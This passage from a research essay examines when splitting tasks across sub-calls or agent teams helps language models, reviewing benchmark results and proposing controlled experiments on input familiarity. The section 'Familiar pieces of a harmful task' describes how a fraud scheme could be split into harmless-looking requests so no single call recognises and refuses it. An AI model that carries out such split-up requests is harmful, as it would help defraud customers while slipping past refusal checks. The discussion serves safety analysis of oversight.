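Splitting a task is harder when one part of the input determines what matters in another. Suppose the first half of a long conversation settles 1,000 yes-or-no details, and the second half shows which one is relevant. A sub-call that reads only the first half has to preserve all 1,000 answers. If it returns a 100-bit summary, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ summaries for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories, so many histories produce the same summary and the combining step can't distinguish them. If the program reads the second half first, it can request the one relevant detail and needs only one bit in reply. An RLM can do this because its root call can go back to a piece with a new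 question, which a program that makes a single pass over the pieces can't do.

This problem may be why sub-calls helped less with LongBench-v2's questions about documents and conversations than with its questions about code. Alizadeh and colleagues point out that code repositories are modular and well organised, so a program can search them for the relevant part. Many questions about documents and conversations instead require a model to combine evidence from the whole text.

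This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The categories also differ in length and style, and an RLM can fail on a conversation simply because its keyword search misses the relevant passage.

### Steps that follow one another

Dividing the work among several agents can also hurt performance when each step depends on the one before. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using up to nine models. In two of the four team designs, an orchestrator divides the work and combines the results. In the third, the agents discuss the task among themselves, and in the fourth they work separately. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same limit on total steps.

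The table gives average success rates, with the best of the four team designs for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% |
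| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

Picking the best team design after seeing the results favours the teams, yet they improved performance substantially only on Finance Agent. To analyse a merger, for example, one agent could read the regulatory news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. These jobs don't depend on each other, and the orchestrator combines the findings at the end.

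In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns. It looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team with an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. The first two agents added nothing, because the lookup is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory. The team also used part of its limited budget on messages, so a larger budget might have reduced the loss.

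Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits the break-even calculation and might explain some of the contrast between the two benchmarks, because single agents score above that level on PlanCraft and below it on Finance Agent. It probably isn't the whole explanation. Single agents do almost as well on SWE-bench Verified as on PlanCraft, but teams lost much less on SWE-bench Verified. Single agents do slightly worse on BrowseComp-Plus than on Finance Agent, but teams also gained much less on BrowseComp-Plus. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to whether agents can work on the parts in parallel, which they judged partly by reading records of the runs.

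A sequential task can still be suitable for splitting. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, each move depended on the one before, but every call received all the information it needed. The PlanCraft teams divided a short chain of steps, which one agent could easily have tracked, among agents with overlapping jobs. Their losses are good evidence against that kind of split, but not against splitting sequential tasks in general.

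### When a necessary step is new

Suppose the manager asks how many payments failed during an outage at the company's bank, and the log doesn't give the date of the outage. If the program can't look up the date, forty sub-calls will lack it just as a single call would. Splitting the question may reveal that the date is missing, but the date has to come from a search tool or a person.

A missing idea is different, because a model may be able to construct it from things it knows. A program could propose a candidate, check it and try again, so that a long series of familiar steps leads to something new. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the check recognises every success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

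1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q*, the chance that a single attempt is right, is one in 10,000, about 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one right candidate. If *q* is zero, no number of attempts is enough. The check also has to be very accurate. When *q* is one in 10,000 and the check accepts one in 1,000 bad candidates, only about 9% of the candidates it accepts will be right.

Mathematics is a good place to test this reply because a finished proof is much easier to check reliably than most other kinds of work. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than *n* to any fixed power above 1. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and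 infinitely many values of *n*.

The companion paper by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, makes it possible to see which parts of the proof were new. Erdős's best arrangement was a rescaled square grid, whose points correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with points from larger number systems. Each system has a degree *f*, which measures its size. In outline, a system of degree *f* supplies *N* = *A*^*f* points, and each point has about *B*^*f* others at distance 1, where *A* and *B* are constants above 1. The number of pairs is then about

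½ × *A*^*f* × *B*^*f* = ½ × *N*^(1 + log *B* / log *A*).

The exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount as *f* grows, which contradicts the conjecture. A simplified version of the proof gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but the mathematician Will Sawin has since improved it to 1.014.

Most of the proof's ingredients were familiar. Mathematicians had already counted numbers of absolute value 1 in a single fixed system and used infinite sequences of these systems in other problems. Alon and colleagues say that letting the degree grow without limit was a new ingredient. They quote the model's reasoning that enormous degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says the model "did not invent something fundamentally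 new". Whether the proof contains a new step or only a new combination of familiar steps depends on how finely we classify steps.

So the result supports the claim that a model can reach an important new idea from largely familiar material, but it isn't evidence for dividing the work among calls. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, without a surrounding program to search through proof strategies, and Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot". It's hard to tell how much trial and error the reasoning involved because OpenAI published a rewritten summary instead of the original output, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

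A second result from 2026 shows that an easy check doesn't make blind search practical. A polynomial map uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the Jacobian conjecture, such a map is always reversible if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. Someone using the AI model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. A brief calculation confirms that its determinant is −2 everywhere and that it sends three different points to the same place. But three polynomials of degree seven have only 120 coefficients each, and these must make all the non-constant terms in the determinant vanish, of which there can be 1,329. Terence Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, on his blog *What's new*, 2026).

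Tao explains the counterexample by splitting the problem into three conditions that he can work towards separately. The map must be reversible near every point, it must send some different points to the same place, and its domain must be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one satisfies the first two conditions fairly easily. For instance, a cubic with three different linear factors can be written as such a product in three ways, so different inputs give the same output. The third condition holds only for a special choice of domain, and Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why it works. Splitting the problem makes the discovery much easier to follow, but meeting the third condition still takes a surprising step.

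Separate calls may be more useful for checking a discovery than for making it. Anthropic reports that after Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, it had subagents review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. They also downloaded 54 papers to check whether the result was already known. Context isolation helps here because an agent that hasn't seen the first proof can't copy its mistakes.

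### When one call is enough

Splitting a task helps little when a single call already handles it well. In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several methods using GPT-4o-mini. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, a chain of thought in one call scored 93.5%. Two methods that wrote a plan and then carried it out in separate calls scored 92.5% and 90.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect the single-call method did well because similar problems appeared in the model's later training.

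On a less routine task, writing a story that includes the answers to five trivia questions, the same two methods scored 62.5% and 64.3%, compared with 49.6% for chain of thought. But the first used more than ten times as many tokens as any single-call method. Liu and colleagues then built a system that chooses a method for each problem, checks the answer and switches methods if the answer seems unreliable. The system used a single-call method about 85% of the time. On a coding benchmark and a reading benchmark, it came close to the best score with about a quarter of the average token use.

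If the whole task is unfamiliar, a developer can make it familiar by training on it. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) does this with chains of GSM8K problems. In one example, Weng earns $10 babysitting, a wallet costs ten times that, and Betty needs $5 more to buy it. James then writes a letter with one page for each dollar Betty still needs, and the final question is how many pages he writes in a year. The model has to solve the whole chain in one context, and training rewards only a correct final answer.

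The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, before and after two kinds of training. The last column is an estimate of the untrained model's accuracy if a program sent it each problem separately, with the earlier answers already inserted. The estimate assumes that errors are independent and that the inserted numbers don't make the problems harder.

| Problems in the chain | Untrained | Trained on single problems | Trained on growing chains | Untrained, separate calls (estimate) |
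| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 82.8% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% | 56.7% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% | 38.9% |

Training on single problems barely helped with chains, so better accuracy on each step wasn't enough. Training on chains helped a lot, but the estimated accuracy with separate calls is still much higher. Splitting is also easy here because the prompt already lists the problems in order and marks where each answer goes.

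The order of training also mattered. The untrained model almost never gets the final answer right on chains of five problems, so reinforcement learning has very few correct answers to reinforce. Training only on chains of five left accuracy at 1.5%. Motwani and colleagues therefore started with single problems and added one at a time. Training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, which gave the next stage more correct answers to learn from. In their simplified theory, the number of attempts needed for a useful training update grows exponentially with chain length when training starts on full-length chains, but only in proportion to length when chains are lengthened gradually.

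*R-HORIZON* (2025) reports a case where training came much closer to replacing the split. Its chains also use each answer to calculate a number in the next problem. A correct answer restores that problem's original number, so each separate call would receive an ordinary competition problem. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 87.3% on single problems from the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, to 24.6% on chains of five. If its errors were independent, separate calls would get about 51% of these chains right. Models in these tests often stopped after answering only some of the problems, which a program that makes a separate call for each problem would prevent.

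The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on chains of four problems. Its accuracy on chains of eight problems from another set, MATH500, rose from 11.8% to 50.6%. Training on single problems instead lowered it to 8.4%. After training on chains, the model solved 94.6% of single MATH500 problems, so solving each problem in a separate call would get about 64% of the chains of eight right. The gap between separate calls and a single call is therefore fairly small, even though these chains were twice as long as the training chains.

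These results fit premise 2, since the models did badly on long chains of problems they could mostly solve, and practice with chains helped. But this training requires access to the model, as well as tasks whose answers a program can check. It may also need repeating for each new kind of task, although some of the benefit carries over. The model trained on chains of school problems improved from 5.1% to 10.5% on the 2024 AIME, but its score on a set of geometry problems fell slightly.

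### Familiar pieces of a harmful task

A program can be locally in distribution, give correct answers and still do something harmful. Suppose someone wants to use the support log for fraud. One sub-call lists customers who seem confused about their payments, another drafts a polite message asking a customer to confirm their card details, and a third writes code to send messages to a list of addresses. Each request resembles ordinary support work. A model given the whole plan would be much more likely to recognise the fraud and refuse to help.

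Context isolation makes this problem worse because each call receives only its own part of the plan. The program could include the purpose of the whole task in every sub-call, but this would make the inputs longer and perhaps less familiar. It also wouldn't help if the root call's description of the purpose were deceptive.

Some AI safety researchers also propose splitting work into small steps, but they choose steps that people can judge. *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that are too complex for a person to judge directly. A person splits a question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. The experiments used algorithmic problems, with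 a simple algorithm in place of the person.

Stuhlmüller and Byun make a related proposal in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). They want developers to build systems from steps that people understand, and to supervise those steps directly instead of training the whole system to produce results that score well.

A step can be easy for people to check but unfamiliar to the model, or familiar to the model but hard for people to check. A person with the rules of a Turing machine can check one of its moves in seconds, even if the prompt looks like nothing in the model's training data. A count over 25,000 tokens of support log may be routine for a model, but checking it would take a person hours. If developers train a root call only on whether the final answer is right, as in the MRCRv2 experiment by Zhang, Li and Khattab, it may also learn a plan for splitting the task that no person has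 reviewed. A person who reviews each sub-call separately could approve all three requests in the fraud example, so someone would also have to review the plan that connects them.

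## What would show that familiar inputs are the cause?

To test premise 1, researchers have to establish that an input is familiar without looking at whether the model handled it correctly. If they count a call as in distribution only when it succeeds, the premise is true by definition, and no miscount in the support-log program could refute it.

The April 2026 essay by Zhang and colleagues comes close to such a definition when it loosely describes the sub-tasks as ones "that the LM can solve". That description is enough for an engineer, who only needs the sub-calls to work, but it doesn't explain why they work. A model may solve a sub-task because it was trained on many like it, because the sub-task is short, or because the sub-task is easy for any model.

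Tong and colleagues avoid the problem because their definition of support depends only on what was paired in training, not on whether the model learned the pairing. Under this definition, premise 1 would be refuted if the model often failed on well-supported inputs. If the model often succeeded on unsupported inputs, that would not refute the premise, but it would suggest that something other than familiarity makes calls reliable.

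### Measuring familiarity without looking at success

The most direct way to tell whether an input is familiar is to search the training data for it, which requires access to the data. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) checked whether any test question, or the background text supplied with it, appeared word for word in the project's own training data. For one dataset, it also removed questions that shared at least two eight-word sequences with a test question. These checks miss paraphrases and did not cover the pretraining data of the models the project started from.

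Exact matching is also too strict a measure of familiarity, since the wording of almost every entry in a support log is new. The same researchers therefore used a score based on shared words to find the training question most similar to each test question. The median similarity was 0.240 for one set of test questions and 0.555 for questions held out from the training data. Part of the higher figure came from background texts that several training questions shared.

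*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) calls it intractable to compare every document in a pretraining corpus with every benchmark example. The researchers instead trained a simple classifier to predict which documents would rank in the top tenth for similarity, and kept the highest-scoring documents for pretraining. The paper reports that models improve with such data. This supports premise 1 better than a correlation would, because the researchers changed the training data and not just the test. However, documents that resemble a benchmark may also be better written, which could also explain the improvement.

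A cheaper measure compares only how often each word occurs. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses the unigram cross-entropy,

−Σ *q*(*w*) × log *p*(*w*),

where *q*(*w*) is the share of word *w* in the benchmark and *p*(*w*) is its share in the training corpus. The value is low when the benchmark's common words are also common in the corpus. Lower values predicted higher accuracy on every benchmark in the study, so a measure that ignores success can still predict it. But this one also ignores word order. "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate" gets the same score as any sensible arrangement of those words, and "revert" looks familiar whichever meaning the user intends.

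The probability that a language model gives to a text does depend on word order. This probability falls with every added token, so researchers usually average its logarithm over the tokens. But the average doesn't reliably show whether a text's length is familiar. A support log is repetitive, so later entries are easier to predict than early ones, and the million-token log could look more familiar than any of its forty pieces. The average can also fail to show that the operation a prompt asks for is unfamiliar. A seven-digit sum is probably about as predictable per digit as a six-digit one, but the model that Tong and colleagues trained on six-digit sums could not reliably do the longer ones.

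Another option is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Measuring the distance between embeddings can therefore detect paraphrases that a word search would miss, but it may not detect a small change in wording that matters a lot. For example, "How many entries report a failed payment?" and "How many different customers report a failed payment?" would probably have very similar embeddings, but they need different combining steps.

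These measures can disagree. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares Dolma, a general training corpus, with collections of text on music, chemistry and mathematical proofs to predict how much a model gains when developers add such text to its pretraining data. When the researchers varied the overlap themselves, using Japanese text, every measure tracked the gain closely. Across the three subjects, however, the measures disagreed about which collection was closest to Dolma. Only the model's remaining loss on each subject after fine-tuning ranked the gains correctly. This loss measures how well the model performs, so using it to measure familiarity would make the explanation circular again.

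Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing two versions of a task that differ in familiarity and in little else. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure was identical. That comparison varies the output, but they also compared common and rare versions of the same operation. For example, they compared shifting letters by thirteen places, which is a popular way to hide spoilers online, with shifting them by two.

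But the familiar version may also be easier. Researchers who control the training can separate the two effects by training one model on version A and another on version B, then testing both models on both versions. If each model does better on the version it was trained on, the versions' relative difficulty can't explain the result.

### Splitting also buys computation

Even if a program's sub-calls have familiar inputs by one of these measures, its success may have another cause. A program with forty sub-calls usually generates much more text than a direct call, and models tend to do better when they generate more. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes that a gain counts only against a baseline that used at least as much of the relevant resources as the program, and that a baseline that used no more than the program can rule a gain out. The resources are reasoning tokens, total tokens,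 money, time, independent samples and tool calls.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this to nine published studies of systems with several agents. The agents beat a single pass by one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared or reversed when the single model could sample several answers. In one of the studies, for example, a single run averaged 67.0% across 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, and a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, but a plain vote on the five agents' answers before the debate averaged 74.7%. These figures show that a single run is a misleading baseline, but they don't show that splitting fails, because debating agents all receive the same question.

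*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single call with several other designs on questions that require several linked facts. Two of these designs split the question. The single call and the other designs all had the same total budget of thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning before it answers. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

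| Thinking tokens | Single call | Split into ordered steps | Split into parallel sub-tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, the models hardly reasoned. At every larger budget, the single call was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. When one call passes a message to another, it computes the message from its own context, so the message can't contain more information about the answer than that context does. A single call that makes perfect use of the whole context is therefore at least as good as any split. They predict that splitting becomes competitive when a model uses its context poorly, for example because the context is long or noisy. The questions in this test fit easily into one context and are probably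 a familiar type, so the result is weak evidence against splitting unfamiliar tasks.

### A test with computation matched

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) compared splitting with baselines that used as much computation, on a list task that gets harder as the list gets longer. Llama 3 70B had to take the letter at a given position in each word of the list and join the letters. The paper's program, RDD, asks the model to split the list, splits the parts again if necessary, solves the smallest parts and merges the answers.

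The baselines were a chain of thought and least-to-most prompting. To use up a similar amount of computation, each baseline produced several answers, and the model then picked the most consistent one. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues estimated computation as

tokens read + 3 × tokens written.

Applying this formula to their token counts shows that both baselines used at least as much computation as RDD at every list length. On 100 lists of 50 words, RDD used 3.47 million units and the chain of thought 3.48 million. On lists of 90 words, RDD used 3.1 million, the chain of thought 7.7 million and least-to-most 10.1 million.

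RDD did not help on lists of fewer than 20 words, but it overtook least-to-most prompting between 20 and 50 words. On a second task, which was to replace each word with its length and reverse the order, RDD overtook chain of thought between five and seven words. The total amount of computation can't explain these gains, because the baselines had more. But how the baselines used it may still matter, because if a single attempt at a 90-word list almost always fails, making more attempts and choosing among them helps little.

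Shorter contexts could explain part of the gain. On 90-word lists, RDD's calls averaged about 2,000 tokens of input and output, compared with about 9,000 for least-to-most prompting. But chain-of-thought calls averaged only 1,800. These averages mix calls that solve a problem with calls that merge or compare answers, so they don't show whether shorter contexts contributed to the gain.

The test doesn't measure familiarity. A list of five words is shorter, easier and probably more familiar than a list of ninety, and any of these differences could explain why the model did well on the pieces.

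### Padding a short question

To separate the effects of length and familiarity, researchers can lengthen the context without changing the task. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) did this by adding whitespace, which contains nothing to distract the model. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, two small open models lost accuracy on every task, by 7% to 48%. Commercial models were generally more robust.

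Tens of thousands of blanks in a row are a very unusual input as well as a long one, so this effect may not come from length alone. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered multiple-choice questions with different kinds of filler in a 4,096-token context.

| Filler | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
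| The same text, hidden from the model | 53.9% |
| Whitespace | 36.0% |

Hidden filler still takes up positions in the context, so it leaves a long gap between the positions the model can read, and such gaps don't occur in training. In a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it at all. Some of the apparent harm from length may therefore come from unfamiliar input. This supports the argument for splitting only modestly, because whitespace did no such harm at 2,048 tokens, and the question-answering test didn't include visible neutral text beyond about 4,000 tokens.

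Two other experiments suggest that length alone doesn't explain why long tasks fail. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), a model handles many small items in one prompt. Adding irrelevant text lengthened the average item from 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates stayed about the same when the number of items didn't change. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tests coding agents on chains of repairs that depend on each other. As the chains grew from one repair to eight, the average score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%, and the median prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. Scores also fell as the number of repairs grew among runs with contexts of about the same length. The cause could be that the combination of repairs is unfamiliar, or that more repairs give the agent more chances to make a mistake.

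If the advantage of splitting grows with task length, that is weak evidence that familiar inputs are the cause, because length alone could also explain it. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) mathematically models a single agent whose accuracy falls as its context grows, and a team that loses some accuracy each time one agent hands work to another. Splitting beats the single agent on every sufficiently long task if the avoidable loss from long contexts is greater than the loss from a handoff, and never does otherwise. This result requires no assumption about what the agents saw in training.

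To test whether shorter contexts explain the program's advantage, researchers could add ordinary, irrelevant text to each sub-call until its context is as long as the direct call's. If the program keeps its advantage, shorter contexts can't be the reason. If it loses the advantage, they would still need to check that the added text hadn't made the inputs unfamiliar.

### Code, repeated attempts and hints

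Researchers can measure how much of a gain comes from exact searching and counting in code by giving the direct model the same coding environment without sub-calls, as Alizadeh and colleagues did.

A program may also gain by making several attempts, for example when it retries a failed step. The fair comparison gives both sides the same number of attempts and the same method for choosing among them. The selection system by Alizadeh and colleagues makes this possible, because it picks from eight runs whether or not the runs use sub-calls. For Qwen3-Coder, the scores were:

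| Benchmark | Eight runs without sub-calls | Eight runs with sub-calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQA | 59.0 | 64.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 50.1 | 59.7 |
| OOLONG | 45.9 | 51.8 |

Sub-calls therefore helped this model in a way that repeated attempts did not. The gain could still come from the sub-calls' extra computation or short contexts rather than from familiar inputs. GPT-5 did better without sub-calls on the first two benchmarks, so the benefit also depends on the model.

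Hints from people or other models could also be the cause, since a prompt that describes a good split contains part of the solution. To control for this, experimenters can give the direct call the same information. Zhang and Khattab gave the direct call similar tips on LongCoT-mini, and it generally did worse.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested RDD with examples of the same letter task and with general examples from other tasks. On lists of 70 words, RDD was 84% accurate with the specific examples and 28% accurate with the general ones. It split the task correctly every time in both tests. The specific examples seem to have helped it solve the pieces (98% correct versus 93%) and merge the results (96% versus 85%). The researchers also changed the wording of the problem between the two tests, so the examples may not account for the whole difference.

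### Changing only what the pieces have in common with training

An experiment on a very small model comes closest to isolating familiarity. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) used a Transformer with 11,856 parameters to find the last digit of *a* × *b* + *c* × *d*. Each letter is a single digit, so there are 10,000 possible questions.

One model, the direct version, trained on 160 whole questions. In the split version, one copy of the model trained on 80 of the 100 possible multiplications and another on 80 of the 100 possible additions. Both versions had 160 training examples, which covered 80% of the pieces but only 1.6% of the whole questions. Ootani ran each version with ten random seeds and tested it on 1,000 new whole questions. The split version averaged 89% and the direct version 21%. A third version, trained on the same 160 whole questions with both products and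 the sum written out, averaged only 31%, so writing out the steps was not enough when the training data covered so few cases.

The split version used two models where the others used one, which may have helped it. Ootani also made a comparison within the split version, which this difference doesn't affect. In one run, the program was right 97% of the time when the addition model received a pair of digits from its training data, and 10% of the time, about as often as a random guess, when it received a new pair. In both cases the whole question was new, and the split, number of calls, prompt length and amount of computation were the same.

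This is good evidence that familiar inputs caused the success, but the case is extreme, because most of the addition models seem to have memorised their examples. In two of the ten runs, the addition model had learned to add in general, and there was no difference between old and new pairs.

### A fuller experiment

A larger experiment could build on the arithmetic test by Tong and colleagues, in which models had to compute 2*x* − 1. Many three-step routes give this result, such as adding 1, doubling, and subtracting 3, or subtracting 2, doubling, and adding 3. Starting from 5, the first route gives 6, 12 and 9, and the second gives 3, 6 and 9.

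Suppose all the models practise doubling, but half also practise adding 1 and subtracting 3, while the other half also practise subtracting 2 and adding 3. Each model then solves the same problems by two routes, one using each set of operations. Each route is familiar to half the models, so any difference in difficulty between the routes cancels out across all of them. The routes also use the same number of calls, and their prompts are almost equally long.

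The researchers would also train half the models in each group to answer 2*x* − 1 directly, so that the whole task is familiar to some models and unfamiliar to others. They would work modulo a large number such as 997, instead of 17, to leave plenty of values of *x* for testing. They would also need to use many formulas, so that the result doesn't depend on one of them.

For comparison, each model would also answer the whole task directly, with three attempts and a vote, using at least as many tokens in total as the three sub-calls. The direct prompt would list the steps too, so that both methods include the same information about how to split the task. The program's code would only copy each answer into the next prompt.

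If familiarity is the cause, splitting should have a different effect in each of the four combinations. The last column gives the closest existing evidence.

| Steps | Whole task | Predicted effect of splitting | Existing evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Large gain | Yang and colleagues, Tong and colleagues, Ootani |
| Familiar | Familiar | Little change | Yang and colleagues |
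| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Little or no gain | Tong and colleagues, Ootani |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | Loss | No direct test |

Tong and colleagues tested unfamiliar whole tasks with unfamiliar steps and found a small gain in one experiment and a loss in another. The only result for a familiar whole task with unfamiliar steps is a proof by Yang and colleagues that a model trained on whole traces can fail when given one of the subproblems alone. No study reviewed here tests all four combinations with the same models and equal computation.

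The most informative comparison is between splitting an unfamiliar task into familiar steps and splitting the same task into unfamiliar ones, because the direct call's accuracy is the same for both. Comparing familiar with unfamiliar whole tasks is less informative, because a direct call may already be almost perfect on a familiar task, which leaves little room for a gain from splitting, whatever its cause.

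If any of the other explanations is right, the gain should disappear once the split and unsplit versions of the task have the same resources and information. Each explanation also predicts that a particular change will bring the gain back, by a similar amount whether the steps are familiar or unfamiliar.

| Explanation | Gain when everything is equal | Change that should produce a gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
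| Familiar inputs | Only with familiar steps | Practising the unfamiliar steps |
| More computation | None | Giving the direct call fewer tokens |
| Several attempts | None | Giving the direct call one attempt |
| Shorter contexts | None | Adding ordinary text to the direct call's prompt |
| Exact code | None | Letting the program calculate in code |
| Hints | None | Removing the list of steps from the direct call's prompt |

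Splitting may help for more than one reason. If it helps somewhat with unfamiliar steps and much more with familiar ones, the difference between the two gains estimates how much of the larger gain is due to familiarity.

### Letting the model choose

In the experiment so far, the researchers supply the split, which tests premises 1 and 3 but not premise 4. In another version, each model would read only the formula and write the three steps itself. It would first practise choosing steps for other formulas, with both kinds of route equally common in the examples. The practice examples would leave out some types of formula, so that choosing a split for them is an unfamiliar task.

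The researchers would then record whether each chosen route is correct and whether it uses the steps the model has practised. A model might choose a correct route made of steps it can't carry out reliably, as GPT-5.2 may have done when it tried brute force on mathematics problems it could partly solve alone. If a model does well with supplied splits but badly with its own, premise 3 holds for these tasks but premise 4 doesn't. If it chooses routes well for familiar types of formula but badly for the others, the root call needs familiar inputs, as the sub-calls do.

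The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% accuracy, each condition needs nearly 400 independent problems. Several of the tests of recursive language models used 50 problems or fewer. Researchers would also have to train many models for each condition, because tiny numerical differences can change whether training succeeds. Ootani found that changing the number of processor threads, which affects only how numbers are rounded, changed the outcome for 49 of 300 random seeds.

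Researchers should also fix the comparisons in advance, so that they can't try several splits and report only the one that happened to do best. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study on tax decisions, is a useful model. Before looking at the main results, its researchers chose which split to compare with a single call. They then adjusted the single call on separate cases until its token use was within 10% of the split's, using the extra tokens for instructions, examples and intermediate work.

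For larger models, researchers could fine-tune copies of one open-weight model on different invented operations. The copies would share their pretraining, so differences between them would come from the fine-tuning. Larger models may generalise more often, as two of Ootani's addition models did. If so, familiar steps would have less of an advantage over unfamiliar ones. But a direct call might also do better on unfamiliar tasks, which would leave less reason to split them.
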